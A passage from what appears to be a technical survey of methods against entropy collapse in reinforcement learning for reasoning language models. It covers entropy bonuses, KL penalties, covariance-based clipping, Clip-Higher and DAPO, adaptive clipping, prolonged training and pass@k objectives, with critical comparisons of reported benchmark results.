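Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, attribute the entropy bonus's poor record to the large number of unsuitable tokens a language model can choose. A classic video game offers about ten actions, most of which lead to a sensible state. A language model chooses among roughly 150,000 tokens, of which only a handful fit at any given position. Suppose the model is certain of the next token, and the bonus moves 1 percent of the probability onto the other 150,000, spread evenly. Entropy rises from 0 to about 0.175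 nats. Moving probability to a single suitable alternative would take a little over 4 percent to raise entropy as much, so the bonus gives more reward per unit of probability moved when the model spreads it over mostly unsuitable tokens.

The damage compounds with length. If each step gives probability $\varepsilon$ to tokens that ruin the argument, a response of $T$ tokens avoids them all with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this is 60 percent for 512 tokens and under 2 percent for 4,096. The formula overstates the danger because reasoning models sometimes notice and repair mistakes.

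Huang and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO under different limits on response length. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 helped at a limit of 512 tokens, but every coefficient they tried hurt once the limit reached 4,096. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points at a limit of 32 tokens and from 64.1% to zero at 512 tokens.

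Their remedy, Trust Region Entropy, computes the bonus over plausible tokens only. One version uses the two most likely tokens, and the other uses the smallest set that holds 99 percent of the probability. The training program rescales the probabilities within this set to sum to 1 and rewards their entropy, so moving probability to tokens outside the set doesn't increase the bonus. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) shows theoretically that an ordinary bonus can fail to help when the space of responses is huge and good ones are rare. It proposes a similar fix, a bonus over a reduced vocabulary with an adaptive coefficient.

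Besides leaking probability into the tail, an entropy bonus acts at positions where there is little to decide. Most tokens in a chain of reasoning have low entropy because grammar and memorised phrasing almost fully determine them. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) argues that a bonus disturbs these tokens, while the useful uncertainty lies in the small minority where the reasoning can branch.

Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, checked whether the entropy added by a bonus helps a model solve new problems. They tracked the share of prompts on which every sampled response failed. A tuned bonus raised entropy, but that share stayed close to its level without a bonus.

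### The reference KL penalty

A reference KL penalty restrains the whole distribution instead of rewarding entropy. With the penalty written out, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{KL}} = L + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

Cui and colleagues varied $\beta$ and found that the penalty did keep entropy stable, but that accuracy got worse.

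The likely reason follows from a standard result. If training maximised reward minus the penalty exactly, it would produce $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$. In the quadratic example, with starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and $\beta = 0.5$, each correct response gains a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the probabilities become 0.657, 0.328 and 0.015 after normalisation. The two correct methods keep their two-to-one ratio, which plain policy gradient would have eroded. But staying close to the starting proportions also limits improvement where the reference model is weak. On a hard problem that it solves once in a thousand attempts, the same factor raises the success rate only to about 0.7 percent.

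In principle, this is one of the few remedies that would preserve variety among correct responses. Cui and colleagues report only entropy and accuracy for it, so their experiment doesn't show whether it preserves the proportions among those responses in practice.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Having found that these general-purpose terms failed, Cui and colleagues turned to individual tokens. Their theory attributes falling entropy to the covariance between log-probability and advantage, so they gave each of the $N$ tokens in a batch its own score:

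$$c_i = \Big(\ln\pi_\theta(y_i) - \overline{\ln \pi_\theta}\Big)\Big(A_i - \bar{A}\Big)$$

The bars denote averages over the batch. A token scores high if its likelihood and advantage are both above average or both below average. Very few tokens have extreme scores. In the first training step, the top 0.02 percent of tokens averaged 5.65, while the top 2 percent averaged only 1.39.

*Clip-Cov* randomly picks tokens with scores between 1 and 5, up to 0.02 percent of the batch, and drops their gradient from the update. *KL-Cov* selects the highest-scoring 0.2 percent of tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model, or 0.02 percent for the 32-billion one. These tokens stay in the update but carry a penalty for moving away from the probability they had when the model wrote the response. This penalty compares the model with its version from a few updates ago, whereas the reference penalty compares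 it with a fixed model from before training.

A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so a likely token's log-probability cannot be far above the average. If the average log-probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is about zero, a token with probability 1 in the only correct response out of eight scores $0.3 \times 2.65 \approx 0.8$, below Clip-Cov's lower limit. A token with probability 0.01 in a wrong response with an advantage of −1 scores about 4.3. Under these assumptions, the extreme scores belong to unlikely tokens in failed responses, so the two methods mostly stop training from making rare choices even less likely, rather than restraining confident successes, as people often describe them. This can still protect good reasoning, because failed responses often share long stretches with successful ones.

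Cui and colleagues trained on mathematics problems and tested on seven benchmarks. The comparison includes Clip-Higher, which raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. The benchmark results are percentages.

| Method | 7B, average | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
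| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

The gains are modest for the smaller model and large for the bigger one. The plain means of the seven scores differ from the reported averages. For the 7B model, they are 39.1 for GRPO, 41.7 for Clip-Cov and 41.1 for KL-Cov, which puts Clip-Cov ahead. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO's plateau level. Experimenters can set the level of entropy by changing the share of clipped tokens in Clip-Cov or the weight of the penalty in KL-Cov.

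Other groups have had mixed results with the same methods. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, neither Clip-Cov nor KL-Cov improved average single-attempt accuracy on mathematics, which was 45.0 percent with GRPO, 45.0 with Clip-Cov and 43.5 with KL-Cov. Pass@64 rose from 71.3 percent with GRPO to 75.8 with Clip-Cov and 74.4 with KL-Cov. A control that dropped the gradients of a few randomly chosen tokens from correct responses had an average accuracy of 44.9 percent and a pass@64 of 73.1, so choosing tokens by covariance helped only when the model had 64 attempts.

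Xu and colleagues found bigger gains, with Clip-Cov scoring 50.7 percent and KL-Cov 50.5, against 45.5 for GRPO. But GRPO itself reached 50.1 when they made one large update per batch of responses instead of eight small ones. This change did not prevent entropy collapse, yet it produced most of the covariance methods' gain over the usual baseline.

### Giving successes less weight

Updates from correct responses drive entropy down, so *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* proposes weakening them. Its method, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

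The paper tests three schedules. The first trains only on failures for half of the run and then raises $\lambda$ steadily to 1. The second raises $\lambda$ epoch by epoch. The third adds 0.05 to $\lambda$ when entropy is above 0.2 nats and subtracts 0.05 when it is below. The third did best, with an average accuracy of 45.7 percent and a pass@64 of 73.2, against 45.0 and 71.3 for GRPO. It holds entropy near the target more precisely than Clip-Higher does, but its gain in accuracy over GRPO is under one point.

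Results outside mathematics were worse. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys formatting and wording instructions, the base model's pass@64 was 80.5 percent. After training on mathematics, it was 70.4 percent with GRPO, 69.1 with Clip-Cov, 68.4 with KL-Cov and 66.1 with the thermostat. The methods that preserved entropy in training therefore lost more coverage than plain GRPO. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that maintaining entropy on mathematics prompts does not necessarily preserve variety elsewhere.

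In the same experiments, two features of the training set-up affected entropy, apart from any remedy. One was the number of *off-policy updates*, which train the model on responses written by a slightly older version of it. Trainers usually split each batch of responses into several updates, and every update after the first is off-policy. Going from one update per batch to four cut the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018 nats. Average accuracy rose by less than a point, and pass@64 fell from 74.4 to 71.3 percent.

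The other is the diversity of the training problems. Training on 616 problems from a few clusters of similar problems gave a final entropy of 0.024 nats, against 0.118 for the full set of about 17,000. Average accuracy was slightly higher on the small set, at 45.1 percent against 44.1, but pass@64 fell from 74.4 to 69.6. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, saw a similar effect when they trained on only 32 problems from medicine, physics or code. Entropy fell much lower than with 1,000 problems, and mixing in commonsense questions made the collapse less severe. Broader training data may therefore protect variety without changing the algorithm, though none of these experiments added questions without a correct answer.

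In these experiments, the entropy bonus most clearly improved calibration. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave noticeably higher probabilities to correct responses than to wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap, which made the model overconfident. A bonus with a coefficient of 0.001 reduced this overconfidence and 0.002 reduced it further, while a negative coefficient, which rewards certainty, made it worse.

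Gu and colleagues also separate successes from failures, but they change how the advantage depends on the difficulty of the prompt. With $p$ as the share of correct responses in a group, they set

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{\beta_1}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta_2}$$

Setting both exponents to 0.5 gives GRPO, and setting both to 0 gives every response +1 or −1. Gu and colleagues started with both at 0 and raised one at a time. Raising $\beta_1$ to 0.5, which gives rare successes extra weight, increased entropy and accuracy and left fewer prompts on which every response failed. Raising $\beta_2$ to 0.5 lowered entropy but also increased accuracy. They call the entropy gained in the first case productive and the entropy lost in the second noisy. These labels are assigned after the fact, based on accuracy, but accuracy rose in both cases,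 which makes it hard to treat the level of entropy as the thing to optimise.

### Balancing the entropy flow

Xu and colleagues try to hold entropy level without choosing a target. Their method, On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), first estimates how much the update at each token will change entropy, using a formula adapted from Hao and colleagues:

$$\Delta H_t \approx -\eta\,A_t\,(1-\pi_t)^2\,(\ln\pi_t + H_t)$$

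where $\pi_t$ is the probability of the sampled token. The method then sorts the tokens into those that raise entropy and those that lower it. Let $U$ be the total of the increases and $D$ the total of the decreases, both as positive numbers. The balancing coefficient is

$$\lambda = \frac{D-U}{D+U}$$

The trainer multiplies the updates that raise entropy by $1+\lambda$ and those that lower it by $1-\lambda$. If $U = 2$ and $D = 6$, then $\lambda = 0.5$, and the totals cancel because $1.5 \times 2 = 3$ and $0.5 \times 6 = 3$. Every token stays in the update, and there is no separate bonus to trade off against the reward. OPEFO makes only one update per batch, so it avoids the effects of off-policy updates.

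On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OPEFO averaged 52.4 percent over six mathematics benchmarks, against 45.5 for ordinary GRPO. GRPO with one update per batch, which is the fair comparison, scored 50.1, so the balancing itself adds 2.3 points. It adds 1.8 on Qwen3-4B-Base. OPEFO's Pass@64 on AIME 2024 was 68.4 percent, against 66.5 for one-update GRPO and 54.9 for the entropy bonus. Entropy stayed smooth throughout under OPEFO but drifted or oscillated under the entropy bonus and Clip-Higher.

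It is unclear how much the balancing contributes. For every method, Xu and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest average on the test benchmarks, which inflates all the scores and makes small differences less reliable. Their ablation compares OPEFO with a version that fixes $\lambda$ at 0.001, which they report as the average value during training. If so, the typical adjustment was a tenth of a percent, a very small change to account for a two-point gain in accuracy. The fixed version scored 49.8. The ablation presents this as an improvement on one-update GRPO, but the row with that label repeats the scores of ordinary GRPO. One-update GRPO scored 50.1 in the main results, so fixed scaling gave no improvement over it.

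### Choosing the positions

Position-Aware Entropy Calibration (PAEC), which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, propose, goes back to the entropy bonus and tries to spend it where the model faces a real choice. At each position it keeps the smallest set of top tokens that together hold 85 percent of the probability, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. It then computes a score from two parts:

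$$s = \frac{H'}{\ln n} + 0.3 \times \frac{2p_2}{p_1+p_2}$$

Here $H'$ is the entropy within the set, $n$ is the number of tokens in it, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the highest and second-highest probabilities. The first part measures how evenly the probability is spread, and the second measures how close $p_2$ is to $p_1$.

Suppose the three ways of treating the quadratic were three possible next tokens, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two make up 90 percent, so the third, the sign error, drops out of the set. The remaining probabilities rescale to two thirds and one third, and the score is $0.918 + 0.3 \times 0.667 \approx 1.12$, out of a possible 1.3. If one token had 95 percent, it would be alone in the set and the score would be zero. The bonus would reward uncertainty between the two good methods without encouraging the error. This works only because the error is the least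 likely option, since the set would keep a mistake with high probability and drop a good method with low probability.

A smooth weighting then gives most of the bonus to roughly the top fifth of positions in each response. In an example from Yang and colleagues, words such as "Therefore", "Since" and "Let" got high weights. PAEC also adds a penalty whenever the weighted entropy falls below a fixed fraction of its value over the first four training steps. The training program treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient, so the model cannot learn to increase the bonus by changing them.

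Using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the base model, Yang and colleagues report the average accuracy of single responses and majority-vote accuracy over five benchmarks. Majority voting takes the most common answer among 8 to 32 samples as the model's answer.

| Method | Majority vote (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.5 | 30.3 |
| Plain entropy bonus | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| Clip-Cov | 37.8 | 31.6 |
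| KL-Cov | 37.8 | 31.6 |
| Adaptive bonus | 38.7 | 32.4 |
| PAEC | 41.6 | 32.7 |

PAEC has a clear lead on majority votes but almost none on average accuracy. Three of the five benchmarks are AIME sets of 30 problems each, and nearly all of PAEC's 6.1-point majority-vote gain over GRPO comes from only nine more correct answers among those 90 problems. The majority-vote score fell to 38.8 without the floor and to 38.3 without the position weights. In smaller comparisons, PAEC also beat GRPO by 75.2 to 71.9 percent on Qwen3-4B-Base and by 10.9 to 7.9 percent on Llama-3.1-8B.

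A majority vote is an odd measure for a method meant to preserve alternatives, because the score depends only on whether the most common answer is right, whatever the other samples contain.

### What the experiments measure

Nearly all of these experiments measure accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, over one attempt or many. A few also test code, medicine, physics or instruction-following. Huang and colleagues also trained on conversations meant to be helpful and harmless, but reported only the reward the responses received. Of these measures, pass@k comes closest to measuring variety, though a model can raise it by finding one correct solution more reliably.

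*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* measures the variety of responses directly, but only in their wording. It counts how many short word sequences are unique across responses and measures how much the responses overlap. The first measure followed entropy closely during training, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Two responses that make the same argument in different words can still score as very different on these measures.

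Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, measured variety of meaning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six methods, among them GRPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. They sorted the valid correct solutions to each problem by core strategy and had human reviewers audit the sorting. They then computed an effective number of strategies, $e^{H(Z)}$, where $H(Z)$ is the entropy over strategies among correct solutions. This number is 2 when there are two equally common strategies. For the quadratic, a two-to-one split gives 1.89, and the four-to-one split after 60 steps of policy gradient gives about 1.65.

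The effective number of strategies shrank in every trained model for which it could be reported, including those trained with remedies for entropy collapse. Higher entropy didn't go with higher accuracy. GTPO, for example, drove entropy almost to zero, yet its larger model solved 71.0 percent of the problems in MATH500. Clip-Cov had the best average at 3 billion parameters, but in its run at 7 billion, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8 to 0.2 percent within 400 steps. Each method had only one run per model size, so the ranking of methods is uncertain.

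Yu and colleagues also found that average token entropy was higher in failed responses than in successful ones in all 12 trained models they compared. Much of the entropy that a remedy preserves may therefore be in wrong answers.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) links a loss of distinct strategies to the sudden late failure of some RLVR runs. Its remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the model to try different strategies and stops any one from dominating training, so it acts on whole strategies rather than token probabilities. Both of these papers count strategies for reasoning problems with checkable answers, where different strategies are meant to reach the same result.

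## Asymmetric clipping

Clipping limits how far training can move a token's probability on one batch of responses. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, noticed that the usual limit of 20 percent restricts how much the probability of rare tokens can rise, but not that of common ones. In a rewarded response, a token with probability 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities cannot exceed 1. The same is true of every token with a probability above $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$.

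Rare tokens also reach their limit much sooner. If only two tokens are possible, rewarding a sampled token with probability $p$ raises its log-probability in proportion to $(1-p)^2$, so the increase is 98 times as large for a token at 0.01 as for one at 0.9. In the DAPO training runs, the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

The remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.2. The rare token's probability can then reach 0.0128 after one batch. The difference is tiny for a single batch, but it compounds. If training rewarded the token in every batch and its probability rose to the limit each time, climbing from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 22 batches under the old limit and 16 under the new one.

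DAPO, the full algorithm, maximises

$$J_{\text{DAPO}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\Big)$$

with $\varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.28$. It differs from the GRPO objective in two other ways. The sum divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally and long responses carry more weight (the *token-level loss*). The algorithm also uses only groups that contain both correct and wrong responses, and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of them (*dynamic sampling*). There is no reference KL penalty.

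Clip-Higher protects rare tokens only in correct responses, because the upper limit does not matter in the others. It does not help a correct method that the model did not sample, or a sound step in a response with a wrong answer.

Clip-Higher also doesn't favour rare methods over common ones. Suppose each method in the quadratic example begins with its own distinctive token. Clip-Higher then raises the limits on both methods by the same proportion, from 0.36 to 0.384 for completing the square and from 0.72 to 0.768 for factoring. This removes a handicap, but ordinary policy gradient still favours the more common method. Clip-Higher also needs a reward to act on, and no stance on assisted dying earns one.

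Yu, Zhang and colleagues kept the lower limit at 0.2 because a larger limit would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero, and the model would then stop sampling them.

### What Clip-Higher added to DAPO

The DAPO team, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They sampled 16 responses per problem and made 16 updates per batch, so clipping had many opportunities to take effect. With symmetric limits, entropy fell quickly and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. With Clip-Higher, entropy stayed higher and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved.

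DAPO found that a slow rise in entropy went with better performance, but that very high entropy often came with gibberish and repetition. Without the token-level loss, entropy rose because training did not suppress overlong, repetitive answers enough. Dividing the loss by the length of each response gave the tokens in those answers too little weight.

The team added its techniques one at a time and measured average accuracy on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts per problem:

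| Technique added | Score (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 30 | |
| Ignoring responses cut off for length | 36 | +6 |
| Clip-Higher | 38 | +2 |
| Gradual penalty for excessive length | 41 | +3 |
| Token-level loss | 42 | +1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 |

Clip-Higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points, a quarter of what dynamic sampling added. The split depends on the order in which the techniques are added, since each may help more or less once others are in place. In the comparison with Clip-Cov and KL-Cov above, Clip-Higher gained almost 14 points on the same benchmark, so its benefit seems to depend heavily on the rest of the set-up. *What Broke & Why* reports that Clip-Higher on its own delayed entropy collapse but did not prevent it.

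### Random rewards and the two limits

Yu, Zhang and colleagues explained Clip-Higher in terms of what the upper limit stops a model from learning. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that clipping changes entropy even when there is nothing to learn. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics, but gave each response a reward of 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability. Without clipping, the upward and downward updates would cancel on average. With both limits at 0.2, entropy fell.

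Clipping on the high side lowers entropy and clipping on the low side raises it, because each discards updates in one direction only. Suppose a rare token has risen past the upper limit by chance. If the next random reward would raise its probability further, clipping discards the update, but if the reward would lower it, the update goes through. On average, training therefore pushes the token back down. For a rare token that has fallen past the lower limit, clipping discards further decreases and lets increases through, so training pushes it back up.

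For natural policy gradient with random rewards, the change in entropy at one position is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx c\,\Big[q_{\text{low}}\big(S_{\text{low}}-H\big) - q_{\text{high}}\big(S_{\text{high}}-H\big)\Big]$$

Here $q_{\text{low}}$ and $q_{\text{high}}$ are the probabilities that a sampled token lies beyond the lower or upper limit, $S_{\text{low}}$ and $S_{\text{high}}$ are the averages of $-\ln \pi$ over those tokens, and $c$ is a positive constant. $H$ is the same average over all tokens, so both inner brackets are positive if the tokens beyond the limits are rarer than average. The two limits then have opposite effects.

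This condition usually holds because a pretrained model puts most of its probability on one token at most positions. A token with probability 0.99 cannot rise by 20 percent and seldom falls by 20 percent, so the tokens beyond the limits are mostly rare. When Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on a network with random weights, whose token distribution is nearly flat, entropy hardly changed.

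The proof covers only positions where the top token has a very high probability, at least about 98.7 percent for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 99 percent at 63 percent of positions before training and at 86 percent after 360 steps. The experiments also include positions where the model has a real choice between tokens, because they measure entropy over whole responses.

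Park and colleagues also tested the limits with real rewards and AdamW, the usual optimiser. They copied a model after its first update on a batch and made the second update with each limit switched on or off. The lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. The use of symmetric limits may partly explain the difference. It takes a 25 percent rise to undo a 20 percent fall, so an upper limit of 20 percent is tighter than a lower limit of 20 percent.

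Entropy also fell when Llama and OLMo models were trained with random rewards. Park and colleagues suggest that falling entropy may explain why random rewards could improve Qwen's scores in earlier work. It can't be the whole explanation, because random rewards had improved Llama's and OLMo's scores little or not at all.

With real rewards, removing the upper limit slowed the fall in entropy but did not stop it, because the rewards themselves also lower entropy. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each setting and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks:

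| Clipping | Pass@32 (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5 | 38.0 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| No lower limit | 50.2 | 35.6 |

Removing the upper limit raised the model's chance of at least one success in 32 attempts (pass@32), but barely changed its chance of success in a single attempt. It may also have made training less reliable. On MATH500, the standard deviation of pass@32 across the three runs was 11.3 points without the limit and 1.2 with it.

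In an earlier version of the paper, Park and colleagues advise removing the upper limit and tightening the lower one from 0.2 to 0.15, which balanced entropy in their set-up. But in a later test of 15 combinations of limits, entropy exploded whenever the lower limit was 0.1. Across those combinations, higher entropy correlated with higher pass@32 but had no clear relationship with average accuracy.

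### Limits that change during training

Because the right limits depend on the model and the stage of training, some methods from 2026 adjust them automatically. ADAPO, the method in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), starts with DAPO's upper limit of 0.28. It multiplies the limit by 1.05 when entropy is below its starting value and by 0.95 when entropy is above it, and keeps the limit between 0.2 and 0.32.

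*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the clipping limits according to how many responses in the group are correct. It argues that fixed limits suppress correct responses most when they are rare. A lone correct response in a group gets a large update, so its tokens tend to reach the limit first, and clipping then removes part of that update.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, make the limit depend on the token's own probability. They point out that Clip-Higher also loosens the limit for common tokens, whose further increases lower entropy. Their upper limit is wider for rare tokens and narrower for common ones. In its linear form, $\varepsilon = \alpha\pi_\theta + \beta$ with a negative $\alpha$, a rewarded token can rise to

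$$\pi_\theta \le \frac{1+\beta}{1-\alpha\,\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\pi_{\text{old}}$$

With the made-up values $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a token at 0.01 can rise to 0.0149 and a token at 0.9 to 0.931. The rare token can rise further than under Clip-Higher, and the common token now has a limit below 1.

Chen, Shi and colleagues apply the same idea to the lower limit, where it has the opposite effect on entropy. A wider lower limit for rare tokens lets training suppress them further when they occur in failed responses. In their experiments, entropy rose steadily when they adjusted the upper limit and fell steadily when they adjusted the lower one.

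They combine the two in three schedules. One raises entropy in the first half of training and lowers it in the second. Another lets entropy fall, raises it before it collapses, and then lowers it again. The third widens the upper limit whenever entropy drops to 20 percent of its starting value, and switches to lowering entropy when entropy exceeds a ceiling that falls over time. They report that on Qwen2.5-7B and its math version, the schedules reduced entropy collapse and improved performance on several benchmarks. All three end by lowering entropy, so by design they preserve rare tokens for part of training and then lose some of them.

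### Prolonged training and new solutions

If Clip-Higher preserves enough variety for the model to keep learning, training should be able to continue far beyond the usual few hundred steps. NVIDIA researchers tested this in a line of work called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following.

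The researchers set the lower clipping limit to 0.2 and the upper one to 0.4, used dynamic sampling, and added a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.0001, for moving away from a reference model. Whenever progress stalled or scores dropped, they replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the trained one and restarted the optimiser, so that the penalty would not limit further improvement.

Plain GRPO lost most of its entropy early. Clip-Higher, the KL penalty and an adaptive entropy bonus each reduced the collapse somewhat, and the team combined Clip-Higher with the KL penalty. Raising the sampling temperature only delayed the collapse. A lower limit of 0.1 produced more entropy but worse results than 0.2. This counts against tightening the lower limit as far as possible, though the comparison didn't include 0.15, the value Park and colleagues recommend.

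Single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points on mathematics and 13.9 on code, and the average score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8. Some of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model had lost points even on simple arithmetic by putting its answers in the wrong kind of markers.

NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* makes a stronger claim about a later model, trained for more than 3,000 steps with an upper limit of 0.28. It reports that this model had high success rates on tasks where the starting model always failed, and that its pass@k kept rising over thousands of steps.

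*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *Scaling Up RL*, compared the same model with its starting point, problem by problem. Both models had at least 1,024 attempts at each problem, and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. Of the 3,404 problems, both models solved the same 2,388 at least once. The trained model solved 48 that the starting model did not, and failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Chance could explain some gains and losses, but not nearly four times as many losses as gains.

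Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics. An earlier ProRL model kept its lead over the starting model on three kinds of puzzle even at the largest number of attempts, which is some of the better evidence for new solutions. On other puzzles the lead disappeared or reversed. In a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model succeeded on 96 percent of questions with one attempt and the starting model on 12 percent, but both reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. In a leg-counting puzzle, the trained model scored 28 percent with one attempt and the starting model 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent.

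*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 20 released models, which rarely solved problems their starting models could not. Its test is weaker because each model got only eight tries per problem.

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and, separately, by imitation on the same dataset. On Minerva, the base model solved 63.2 percent of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 55.2 percent after DAPO and 66.9 percent after imitation, although DAPO was better on a single attempt. DAPO reduced the number of problems the model could solve on four of six benchmarks, while imitation reduced it on none. Including Clip-Higher in DAPO was not enough to prevent these losses, but the experiment compares complete recipes, so it does not measure how much Clip-Higher helped.

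Training for longer did not solve the problem either. *BroRL* (2025) started from the 3,000-step ProRL v2 model, which had stopped improving. More training with the same recipe raised its average score on logic puzzles to 62.10 before it fell to 61.45. Sampling more responses per problem instead raised the score to 63.09 and also improved results in mathematics and code.

Final answers became less varied even as token entropy rose. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each mathematics problem and computed the entropy of both the tokens and the final answers. From the starting model to ProRL, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats, while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29, and answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Accuracy improved by about 11 points in the first case and 18 in the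 second. When a problem has one correct answer, training should make the final answers agree more.

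## Training on pass@k

Entropy bonuses and clipping limits change how an update treats individual tokens, but each response is still scored separately. Pass@k training instead rewards a set of $k$ responses if at least one is correct, so a model can score well by making $k$ different attempts, even if most of them fail.

### The objective and its gradient

If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, then $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The objective for that prompt, and its gradient by the chain rule, are

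$$J_k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \nabla_\theta J_k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

Ordinary RLVR maximises $p$, whose gradient is $\nabla_\theta\, p$. On any single prompt, both objectives therefore push the parameters in exactly the same direction, and pass@k only multiplies the push by a weight. For $k = 8$:

| Success rate $p$ | Pass@8 | Weight $8(1-p)^7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.077 | 7.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.570 | 3.83 |
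| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.0625 |
| 0.9 | 0.99999999 | 0.0000008 |

The weight is above 1 for prompts that the model solves less than about 26 percent of the time. Training shifts toward these hard prompts and practically stops on prompts the model mostly solves, which removes most of the overtraining described earlier.

Training on pass@k does less for variety among correct responses. The weight depends only on the prompt's overall success rate, so a rare correct method gets the same advantage as a common one. In the quadratic example the success rate is 0.9, and pass@8 shrinks each update about a millionfold. Training on that prompt nearly stops, so factoring would stay near 60 percent, completing the square near 30 percent, and the sign error near 10 percent. On a hard prompt, where the weight is large, the drift towards the more common method continues.

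### From groups of attempts to advantages

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to compute the reward. The literal version, *full sampling*, splits the responses to a prompt into groups of $k$, gives each group the highest reward in it, and computes advantages across groups. Every response receives its group's advantage, so a wrong answer gets credit if it shares a group with a right one. With $k = 8$, 32 responses make only four groups, so the advantage estimates are noisy.

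*Bootstrap sampling* forms more groups from the same responses. The trainer draws $k$ responses at random from the pool, repeats this until there are as many groups as responses, and gives each response the sum of the advantages of the groups it belongs to. On a maze task, this reached about the same pass@k with 32 responses per prompt as full sampling did with 128.

The *analytical* version replaces the random draws with an average over every possible group. If $M$ of the $N$ responses are wrong, the share of groups containing a success is the usual pass@k estimate, $\bar R = 1 - \binom{M}{k}/\binom{N}{k}$. The group rewards have a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{\bar R(1-\bar R)}$, and the advantages are

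$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-\bar R}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(1-\bar R - \binom{M-1}{k-1}\Big/\binom{N-1}{k-1}\right)$$

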